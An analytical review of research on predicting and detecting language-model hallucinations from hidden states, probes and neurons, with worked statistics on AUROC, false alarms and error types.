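All nine methods need labels or references, but of different kinds. Prediction can rely on labels for other questions, because a researcher can collect them in advance, but not on the right answer to the question being scored, because anyone who had that answer would not need the detector.

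### What a finished answer adds

Hu and colleagues score each token of an answer and use the highest score as the answer's score. In the false sentence "The capital of the United States is Shanghai!", the word "Shanghai" scores 0.73. When the sentence names Washington instead, every token scores below 0.01. The question is the same, so the difference comes from a word that is already in the answer.

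When a model samples its answers, it can give both right and wrong answers to the same prompt, and a detector that reads only the prompt has to score them all the same. This limits the detector's performance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. Even a detector that knew these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.80, while one that read the answers could reach 1. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid this limit by always taking the model's most probable token, which gives each question one fixed answer.

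A direction found in one set of finished answers may not even work on another. Lee, Seo and Lim computed a direction from the answers supplied with TruthfulQA, on which their best probe had an AUROC of 0.943 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 817 answers that the model wrote itself, the direction's AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. Its cosine with a direction computed from the model's own answers was −0.095. This was a small pilot with one model, but it gives reason to doubt that such a direction would work at the end of the question, before the answer begins.

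### Trivia, birth years and sums

According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic tested a similar prompt-only probe on the company's own models in 2022. Several teams followed in 2024, and some also used the first answer token or a short stretch of the answer.

Their own study is broader and covers six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model, then computed the correctness direction from other trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five more datasets. These datasets cover the countries of cities, the birth years of notable people, the winners of Olympic gold medals, simple sums, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

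They compared the direction with the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with a text-only classifier. The classifier predicts the model's success from a numerical summary of the question made by a separate OpenAI model, and has no access to the hidden states of the model that answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Questions | Correctness direction | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
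|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 | 0.502–0.643 |
| Birth years | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 | 0.499–0.637 |
| Cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 | 0.500–0.758 |
| Simple sums | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 | 0.499–0.913 |
| Olympic medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 | 0.500–0.665 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 | 0.503–0.598 |

On trivia itself, the text-only classifier in the table, a logistic regression, beat the hidden-state direction in five of the six models. A more flexible text-only classifier, based on decision trees, beat it in all six. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the decision trees had an AUROC of 0.896, and the direction had 0.804. Much of what the direction detects on trivia could therefore be a question's topic or general difficulty, which are visible in the text.

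The results on new subjects are better evidence of information specific to the model. The direction beat both text-only classifiers in every model on birth years, cities and sums, and in five of six models on medals. But this comparison favours the direction, because the text-only classifiers had learned only which kinds of trivia question were hard. A stricter test would be to train these classifiers on questions about some cities and measure whether adding the hidden state improves their predictions for other cities.

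Fame may explain part of the transfer. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. A signal for how familiar a name is would work across cities, people and medals, even if the model never evaluated its own answer. It would also give high scores to some wrong answers, such as the one for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model got wrong by ten years.

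The direction failed on GSM8K in all six models, but a direction computed from GSM8K itself classified 65–67% of new GSM8K questions correctly, so the hidden states did contain some signal. The useful direction for school mathematics seems to differ from the one for trivia, just as the factual direction differs between kinds of statement. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly nearly perpendicular to one another, with cities and birth years the main exception.

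The threshold may not carry over to a new subject even when the ranking does. For Ministral 8B, the detector's AUROC on cities was 0.840, but its accuracy was 50.0% with a threshold set on trivia and 77.4% after training on cities. With the trivia threshold, detection accuracy on GSM8K was 50.0–50.3% for all six models. The models had answered as few as 11% of those questions correctly, so the accuracy figure must weight both classes equally, which makes 50% equivalent to guessing. The best threshold for the personalization probe of Sun and colleagues varied in a similar way. Using such a detector on a new subject would require labelled questions from that subject to set the threshold, even if the direction stayed the same.

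### Code before it is written

Programs are convenient for this kind of study because researchers can run tests to check whether they work. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench collection, and the model's first attempt passed the tests for 40.1% of the tasks. A logistic-regression probe on the last prompt token predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, which attempts would pass.

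Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, so the probe could be measuring prompt length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco therefore fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, using only the training tasks, and subtracted the part that length predicted. The probe's AUROC on the remainder was 0.842, so prompt length explains little of its performance. Three nonlinear models given only prompt length did no better than the simple length-only model.

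The same control for difficulty is missing. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard. Suppose each level made up a third of the tasks and the model passed 80%, 35% and 5% of them, for an average of 40%. A detector that recognised only the level would then have an AUROC of about 0.85, similar to the probe's value after the correction for length. The real figures may differ, but a probe could reach a high AUROC without any information about whether this particular model can solve a particular task. Testing the probe separately within each level would show whether it detects more than difficulty.

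Answer length may also explain part of the probe's success. Di Cicco stopped each attempt after 1,024 tokens, so a program that needed more would fail even if the model could have written it correctly. The probe may be partly predicting which tasks require long programs.

The choice of layer is less of a concern here, because Di Cicco chose among layers 29 to 36 using only the training data in each of 50 random splits of the tasks. Choosing the layer by its test score would have made the detector look better than it is. The reported margin of ±0.008 covers only the variation between these splits. The uncertainty about new tasks is larger, since the study used only 444 tasks and one model.

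In data from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, a detector scores much higher when its layer is chosen after seeing the test results. For Llama 3.3 70B, the layer chosen on trivia gave an AUROC of 0.835 on sums and 0.499 on GSM8K, while the best layer for each dataset would have given 0.979 and 0.625. The higher figures are a reason for later studies to look at those layers, but they overstate how well the original detector works.

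### Summaries and the concepts in an article

A summary can contain an error because it departs from its source, even if what it says is true. Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles. A second model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary for hallucination from 0 (faithful) to 1 (entirely unfaithful).

The predictors came from a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions. For each direction, the researchers took its greatest strength at any token of the article, then fitted a linear model to predict the hallucination score from these strengths. At layer 11, the best of the five layers they tried, the linear model explained 27.1% of the variation in scores for articles not used in the fitting, a correlation of about 0.52. It also predicted whether a score would be above or below the median with 73.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. At layer 18, the last layer they tried, predictions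 were no better than chance.

This counts as prediction for single summaries, since the predictors come from the prompt alone. But it needs to be checked against article length, which could explain part of the result. A concept's greatest strength over 2,000 tokens will usually exceed its greatest strength over 200, so the predictors reflect length even if the concepts do not. Long articles may also be harder to summarise faithfully.

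An intervention gives some support for a causal link. The researchers switched off the ten directions that contributed most to the predictions and had the model summarise the 252 worst cases again. The average hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. Since these cases were chosen for their extreme scores, some fall is likely after almost any change to the model, so the result should be compared with the effect of switching off ten other active directions.

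### Do angles add anything to a projection?

The angle between two concept directions can't predict which answers will be false, because for a given model and layer it is the same for every question. Hallucination detectors use other cosines, such as the cosine between a hidden state and a word vector.

A cosine of that kind ranks answers in the same order as a projection when all hidden states have the same length. Armstrong and colleagues scale every state to length 1, so their score is both a projection and a cosine.

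The most striking result for cosines comes from Bhatia and colleagues. They used prompts in which a small cue determines the right reading, such as "river" before "bank". At each layer, they listed the words whose vectors best matched the hidden state of the last prompt token, then divided them into words that fit the context and words that fit the competing reading. The contextual alignment score (CAS) is the share of the total alignment that goes to the first group:

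CAS = Σ |cos(h, v)| over fitting words / Σ |cos(h, v)| over all listed words

If the cosines are 0.30 for "river", 0.20 for "water", 0.10 for "money" and 0.05 for "finance", the score is 0.50 / 0.65, or 0.77. Because the formula ignores signs, the score would still be 0.77 if the state pointed away from "money" and "finance", with cosines of -0.10 and -0.05.

Across four small models of up to about 1 billion parameters, the final-layer score had a correlation of −0.863 with the hallucination rate (here, the error rate). Treating this as a prediction has two problems. First, someone has to know that the bank is a river bank before dividing the words into groups. Second, the model chooses its next token by multiplying the final hidden state by these same word vectors, so a low score there largely means that the model is already about to pick a word from the wrong group.

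It is also unclear whether the correlation of −0.863 is across single examples or group averages. The paper presents each point as one example, but only a group of examples can have a rate. If the scores followed a bell curve, their correlation with a yes-or-no outcome could not exceed about 0.80 in size, so −0.863 would require either scores that fall into two clusters or averaging over groups. A correlation between group averages can be high even when the score predicts single answers poorly. The method may be more useful for showing when the reading changes. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, words about rivers dominated at layer 15, but words about money dominated by layer 23.

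Other detectors measure how much the hidden state changes between layers. Alansari and colleagues select every second layer, compare each with the next selected layer using a cosine and a second measure of distance, and average the results over all the tokens of the answer. They feed these averages to a small neural network along with similar measures for attention and the probabilities of the chosen words. The cosine measures how much the hidden state changes direction between layers, but not whether the new direction is closer to anything true.

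In Mir's study of GPT-2, the average movement between layers was 0.263 for both true and false statements, so the amount of movement did not help to tell them apart. The cosine with a vector from an outside text encoder did separate them, after training on labelled statements to make it high for true ones and low for false ones. A classifier using these measures had an AUROC of 0.959. However, the published cosines conflict. A table gives final averages of 0.855 and −0.285, while a plot shows about −0.15 and −0.20 for most layers. The encoder also has to read the finished statement, so this cosine cannot be computed before the answer is written.

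Hu and colleagues project each answer token onto the roughly 5% of directions that barely affect the output of the final vocabulary matrix. They call the span of these directions the reasoning subspace, on the theory that it holds intermediate work that does not directly affect the next word. A small neural network then scores the projections. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.928 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.929 with Llama 3.1 8B.

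The choice of subspace did matter. On another set of questions, NQ Open, the AUROC with Qwen was 0.840, compared with 0.676 for randomly chosen directions of the same kind. However, the makeup of the test set may have raised these values. The team trained the detector on questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of ten attempts. The test set combined a quarter of such questions with every question that the model never answered correctly. The second group supplies only wrong answers, so a score that reflected question difficulty would also do well.

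### How far one direction goes

The simplest explanation of the signal may be enough, at least for finished answers. Lee, Seo and Lim tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on three datasets and obtained these average AUROCs:

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection on the difference of means | 0.834 |
| The same, plus four further dimensions | 0.891 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
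| Everything except the difference of means | 0.499 |

They conclude that a shift between the class means dominates the signal. The last row doesn't prove this, because removing the difference between the class means would reduce a linear probe to about chance almost wherever the signal lay. In the first worked example, the difference of means for the four vectors was (4, 3), but a better direction separated the classes perfectly. Removing (4, 3) leaves both the right and the wrong answers at −0.2 and 1.8 along the remaining dimension, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

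Logistic regression, in the third row, also scores an answer by a single projection, but on a better direction. Replacing it with a neural network changed the AUROC by at most 0.002, and none of twelve more elaborate designs, some of which tracked changes between layers, did better. On these datasets, a well-chosen projection seems to capture nearly everything that the more complicated geometry does. The best direction still depended on the data, since the differences of means for different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12.

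Armstrong and colleagues found that, in one case, a large and consistent difference of means gave a useless direction. They compared two ways of finding a direction for multiple-choice science questions. The first subtracted the state for an empty answer from the state for the right one. The differences were very consistent, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 to 49, but choosing answers by this direction was right only 26–35% of the time. The direction mostly detected that some answer was present. The second method subtracted the states for wrong answers instead, which lowered the ratio to between 8 and 10 and raised the accuracy to 45–67%.

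### From English to Arabic

A detector that measures something general about hallucination should still work when the same questions are asked in another language. Alansari and colleagues tested this with 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation. They trained a detector on answers in one language and tested it in both. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | English to English | Arabic to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic |
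|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.699 | 0.573 | 0.647 | 0.507 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.700 | 0.439 | 0.789 | 0.433 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.698 | 0.597 | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.829 | 0.573 | 0.760 | 0.734 |

Transfer between languages was nearly complete in Phi-4-mini, but in SILMA-9B the detectors did worse than guessing. Even successful transfer required a batch of answers in the new language, though not their labels, because the researchers rescaled the measurements separately for each language.

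The AUROCs are less reliable for the transfer test on HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. One detector for Phi-4-mini had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 97.77% in every run. A detector that flagged all 206 test answers would get exactly this score if 197 of them were hallucinated. In that case, the AUROC for this model would depend on the ranking of just nine correct answers.

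These detectors all work on finished answers. The studies of trivia, code and summaries did not test whether a signal taken from the prompt also predicts hallucinations in translation.

### False alarms when hallucinations are rare

Most of these datasets contain many wrong answers, but a model in everyday use may hallucinate far less often. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 (5%) are hallucinated and 9,500 are correct. Suppose also that the detector has an AUROC of 0.80, about the value for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, and that its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for hallucinated and correct answers.

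An AUROC of 0.80 means that the two class averages are √2 × 0.842, or 1.19, standard deviations apart. To catch 80% of the hallucinations, the threshold must be 0.842 standard deviations below their average, which is 0.35 standard deviations above the average for correct answers. About 36% of the correct answers score above that threshold.

| AUROC | Hallucinations caught, out of 500 | False alarms, out of 9,500 | Share of alarms that are right |
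|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 400 | 3,455 | 10% |
| 0.80, stricter threshold | 162 | 475 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 400 | 654 | 38% |

With the first threshold, nine out of ten alarms are false. The stricter threshold limits false alarms to 5% of correct answers but misses two thirds of the hallucinations. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.95, similar to the best results on finished answers, raises more false alarms than correct ones.

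Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Refusing to answer would block more than a third of the questions the model could have answered correctly. Looking up a source before answering has a much smaller downside, and a company could reasonably do it for 3,855 questions to check 400 of the 500 likely to go wrong.

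## Why do some hallucinations look like correct answers inside the model?

A model can reach a false answer through the same internal steps as a true one. "Chicago" appears often in text about Barack Obama, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". It recalls a real association between Obama and Chicago, but that association doesn't answer where he was born. A model that gives "Portland" as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston is guessing, because it has no association with her to recall.

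Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. If so, detectors should catch the Portland error far more easily than the Chicago one. The paper gives Obama having studied in Chicago as an example of a true completion, but he taught there and studied elsewhere, so the association misleads people too.

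### Sorting errors by blocking attention

Cheang and colleagues had two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, complete 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They then ran each prompt again while preventing later tokens from attending to the person's name. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes.

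The threshold was the average change for correct answers. Wrong answers above it are associated hallucinations, because they depend heavily on the subject, and those below it are unassociated hallucinations.

| Class | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's errors, but the share depends on how well known the person is. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, Llama's answers were 5% correct, 1% associated hallucinations and 94% unassociated hallucinations. Among those with the most page views, its answers were 52% correct, 14% associated hallucinations and 34% unassociated hallucinations. Associated hallucinations therefore rose from about 1% to 29% of all errors. Users probably ask more about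 well-known subjects, which would make associated hallucinations more common in everyday use than in the full dataset.

The threshold guarantees part of the result. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so associated errors must show a strong flow of information from the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and report a further test in which they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name. Correct answers and associated errors again changed much more than unassociated errors. But information from the name can reach the last token only through attention, so this test should affect largely the same answers.

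The threshold probably also selects confident errors. Hiding the subject can change the model's output a lot when the model gives one name a probability of 0.9, but less when it spreads the probability over hundreds of names. If so, the way associated errors are selected almost guarantees that a detector based on the answer's probability will fail on them.

### What the hidden states reveal

In the early layers of Llama, pairs of last-token states from the same class had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, this had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues explain that information about the subject pushes the states apart, and that when little of it reaches the last token, the states stay similar because of the wording their prompts share.

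These cosines compare different prompts within one class, so they don't show that correct answers and associated errors overlap. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between pairs is roughly the squared length of their mean. An average cosine of 0.2 therefore means the class mean has a length of about 0.45. Two classes could have means of that length pointing in opposite directions, and a probe would then separate the classes easily.

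Detectors provide a more direct test. The researchers trained each detector on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of a single kind, then tested it on 200 of each. The table gives AUROCs averaged over five splits of the data.

| Information used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
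| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

With a threshold of 0.5, Llama's last-token probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. The probe for associated errors caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. The second result is better than guessing, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors, but a detector this weak would have little practical use.

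Even the good results may reflect how well known a person is more than whether the answer is true. Page views, which require no access to the model, gave an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama's unassociated errors, so a probe could do well by recognising obscure people. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a family of Polish language models could separate famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet the models still wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. The probability of the answer also detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states did. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) therefore argues for measuring how much hidden states improve detection beyond several output signals combined.

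A single overall score can hide a detector's weakness on one kind of error. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on the kind that makes up 16% of Llama's natural mixture of errors and 0.93 on the other kind, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions that it would get wrong. They used 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors, with refusals as the new answers, and 1,000 questions that Llama had answered correctly, with its answers unchanged. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about as often as it refused questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of the new questions that had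 led to such errors.

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions about the most popular people, with 520 correct answers, 140 associated errors and 340 unassociated errors. Under the first set of rates, it would still give 367 correct answers, 101 associated errors and 61 unassociated errors. Its error rate on the questions it answers would fall from 48% to 31%, but the share of errors that are associated would rise from 29% to 62%.

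These results come from testing two base models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on short completions about people. The four relations may also produce the two kinds of error at different rates, which would let a probe gain accuracy by detecting the type of question. Testing within each relation would rule this out.

### Does the model know the right answer?

When a wrong answer is strongly associated with the subject, the model may or may not also know the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can be confidently wrong even when they know the right answer, and *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations separately by whether the model knows the answer and how certain it is.

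Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, about half in total, but chose "Mos" because it had the highest single probability, 0.312.

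An error counts as a commitment failure if the right answer's total is at least 0.2. In instruction-tuned models, the share of errors that were commitment failures rose from 16% in the smallest models to 41% in Qwen2.5-72B and 47% in Llama-3.1-70B.

Nearly half of the largest model's errors were commitment failures, but these do not all show that the model had stored the right answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model chose a token that could begin the right answer and then continued differently, for example with "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The model may have given "Adam" its probability as the start of "Adam Levine". Cases in which the chosen token could not begin the right answer are better evidence, and they make up 10.2% of errors in Llama-3.1-70B and 6.0% in Qwen2.5-72B. Some commitment failures may also be correct answers, because an answer counted as wrong if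 it did not contain a listed form of the right answer.

In the clearer cases, the wrong token's average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 0.30 in the base models. Instruction tuning thus seems to make models more confident in some errors, which fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that an answer's probability does not reveal associated errors.

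The two studies differ on how much can be detected from the hidden states, but they tested different things. Yeom and colleagues' probes at the last prompt token had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87 in instruction-tuned models and 0.50 to 0.63 in the Llama base models. Cheang and colleagues tested only base models, so detection might be somewhat better in chat models. However, Yeom and colleagues' probes predicted errors of any kind on multiple-choice questions, so their scores do not show that they can detect commitment failures.

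### When a common association beats a clue

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what models know by asking them questions. Each of the 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar candidates, then adds a fact that rules one out. For each question, they also asked two others to check whether the model knows the relevant fact about each candidate.

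Four model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek), each tested at two reasoning settings, chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. In 36% to 80% of these errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the error rate was at most 3.4%. The models therefore often had the facts but failed to use them when comparing the candidates.

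Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest that associations common in the training text can outweigh the clue. In a follow-up, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, express the idea as a product of two ratios:

odds of the right answer = (prior strength, right / wrong) × (fit with the question, right / wrong)

If the wrong association is 20 times as strong beforehand but the question fits the right one five times better, the odds of right to wrong are 5 to 20. The model would then assign the wrong answer a probability of 80%.

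The first study does not establish this mechanism, because its theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the candidates, which guarantees that the more common association prevails. Tong and colleagues provide better evidence in the follow-up, where they trained three models further on facts about invented people and varied how often one fact appeared. The more often it appeared, the more it biased the models towards the person it described.

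Fame alone did not explain the errors. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of all questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. This is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' results. Their models made more associated errors about popular people, but correct answers increased by more, and the models made fewer errors overall.

Hidden-state detectors did poorly on these questions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. The best detector improved from 0.65 to 0.73 on the questions for which the model had learned both facts, so errors about learned facts are not always the hardest to detect. A separate checker reached 0.987, but it compared the answer with both profiles, which the model did not have.

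Tong and colleagues found that single keywords influenced correct answers as strongly as wrong ones. Their detector therefore removes an influential keyword and tests how the model's preference changes. The model often switches to the other candidate answer if its original answer was wrong, but tends to become uncertain if it was right. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on the questions with known facts. The method needs an alternative answer for comparison and many runs of the model, but it can reveal a competing association that a single hidden state may not.

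### Are there hallucination neurons?

Other studies look for signs of hallucination in individual neurons, the units inside each MLP. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that hallucinations can be predicted from fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP's output at the answer tokens, then trained a logistic regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

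The selected neurons identified hallucinations on new trivia questions with 70% to 84% accuracy across six models, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. Accuracy on questions about invented things was 97% in Llama-3.3-70B but 43% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing. Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, back down when a user doubted their answers, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons cause excessive compliance, not only factual errors.

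*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the detection test in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of that model. Detection worked again. In Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on a set of web searches.

The evidence that particular neurons carry the signal was unreliable. If two neurons are nearly always active together, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, almost arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with a neuron the method had left out. Resampling the training data also changed the selection considerably, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. Probe directions can be arbitrary in the same way.

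Cavus and colleagues' results only weakly support the causal claim, though they consider it confirmed. Switching the neurons off in Gemma lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, although removing a cause of hallucination should raise accuracy. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected neurons. The experiment measured accuracy rather than compliance, so it does not refute Gao and colleagues' interpretation.

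The neurons also transfer unevenly. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models on six subjects and found that the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within a subject to 0.563 on a different one. Their subjects included financial sentiment and insecure code, where a "hallucination" is a wrong classification. Transfer between factual datasets can be better. In Cavus and colleagues' study, a detector trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedical questions had only 0.626 on trivia.

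### Which errors geometry can catch

Detecting hallucinations from the geometry of hidden states works best when the model has little knowledge of the subject. The prompt's hidden states then lack the usual signs of recall, and a probe can detect this before the model generates an answer. This may also help some probes that use only the prompt transfer between subjects.

Confident errors about familiar subjects are much harder to catch, whether the model has learned something false or fails to use a correct fact it has learned. Telling these two cases apart requires a separate test of the model's knowledge, which Cheang and colleagues did not include. The hallucination control in Yang and colleagues' study of rotating directions has the same uncertainty, because its consistently wrong answers may mix associated and unassociated errors.

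Probing the finished answer may help detect these hallucinations. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the key words of the question in 12 models and checked whether the prediction of a probe on the answer changed. It changed for some answers, which tended to be more accurate and to concern more popular subjects. For others it stayed the same because the probe was relying on information from the answer itself, which doesn't exist before decoding. Luo and colleagues also did not separate associated errors from the rest, so their results don't show whether a probe on the answer's hidden states would detect them.

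Errors caused by a user's history may resemble associated hallucinations. The history supplies a name that the model can retrieve confidently, and Sun and colleagues showed that the model could often answer correctly without the history. If so, a detector that recognises missing knowledge would miss many of these errors. Nobody has tested this. Researchers could apply Cheang and colleagues' method to PFQABench, blocking attention to the history instead of the subject, and measure detection separately for the answers that depend most on the history.
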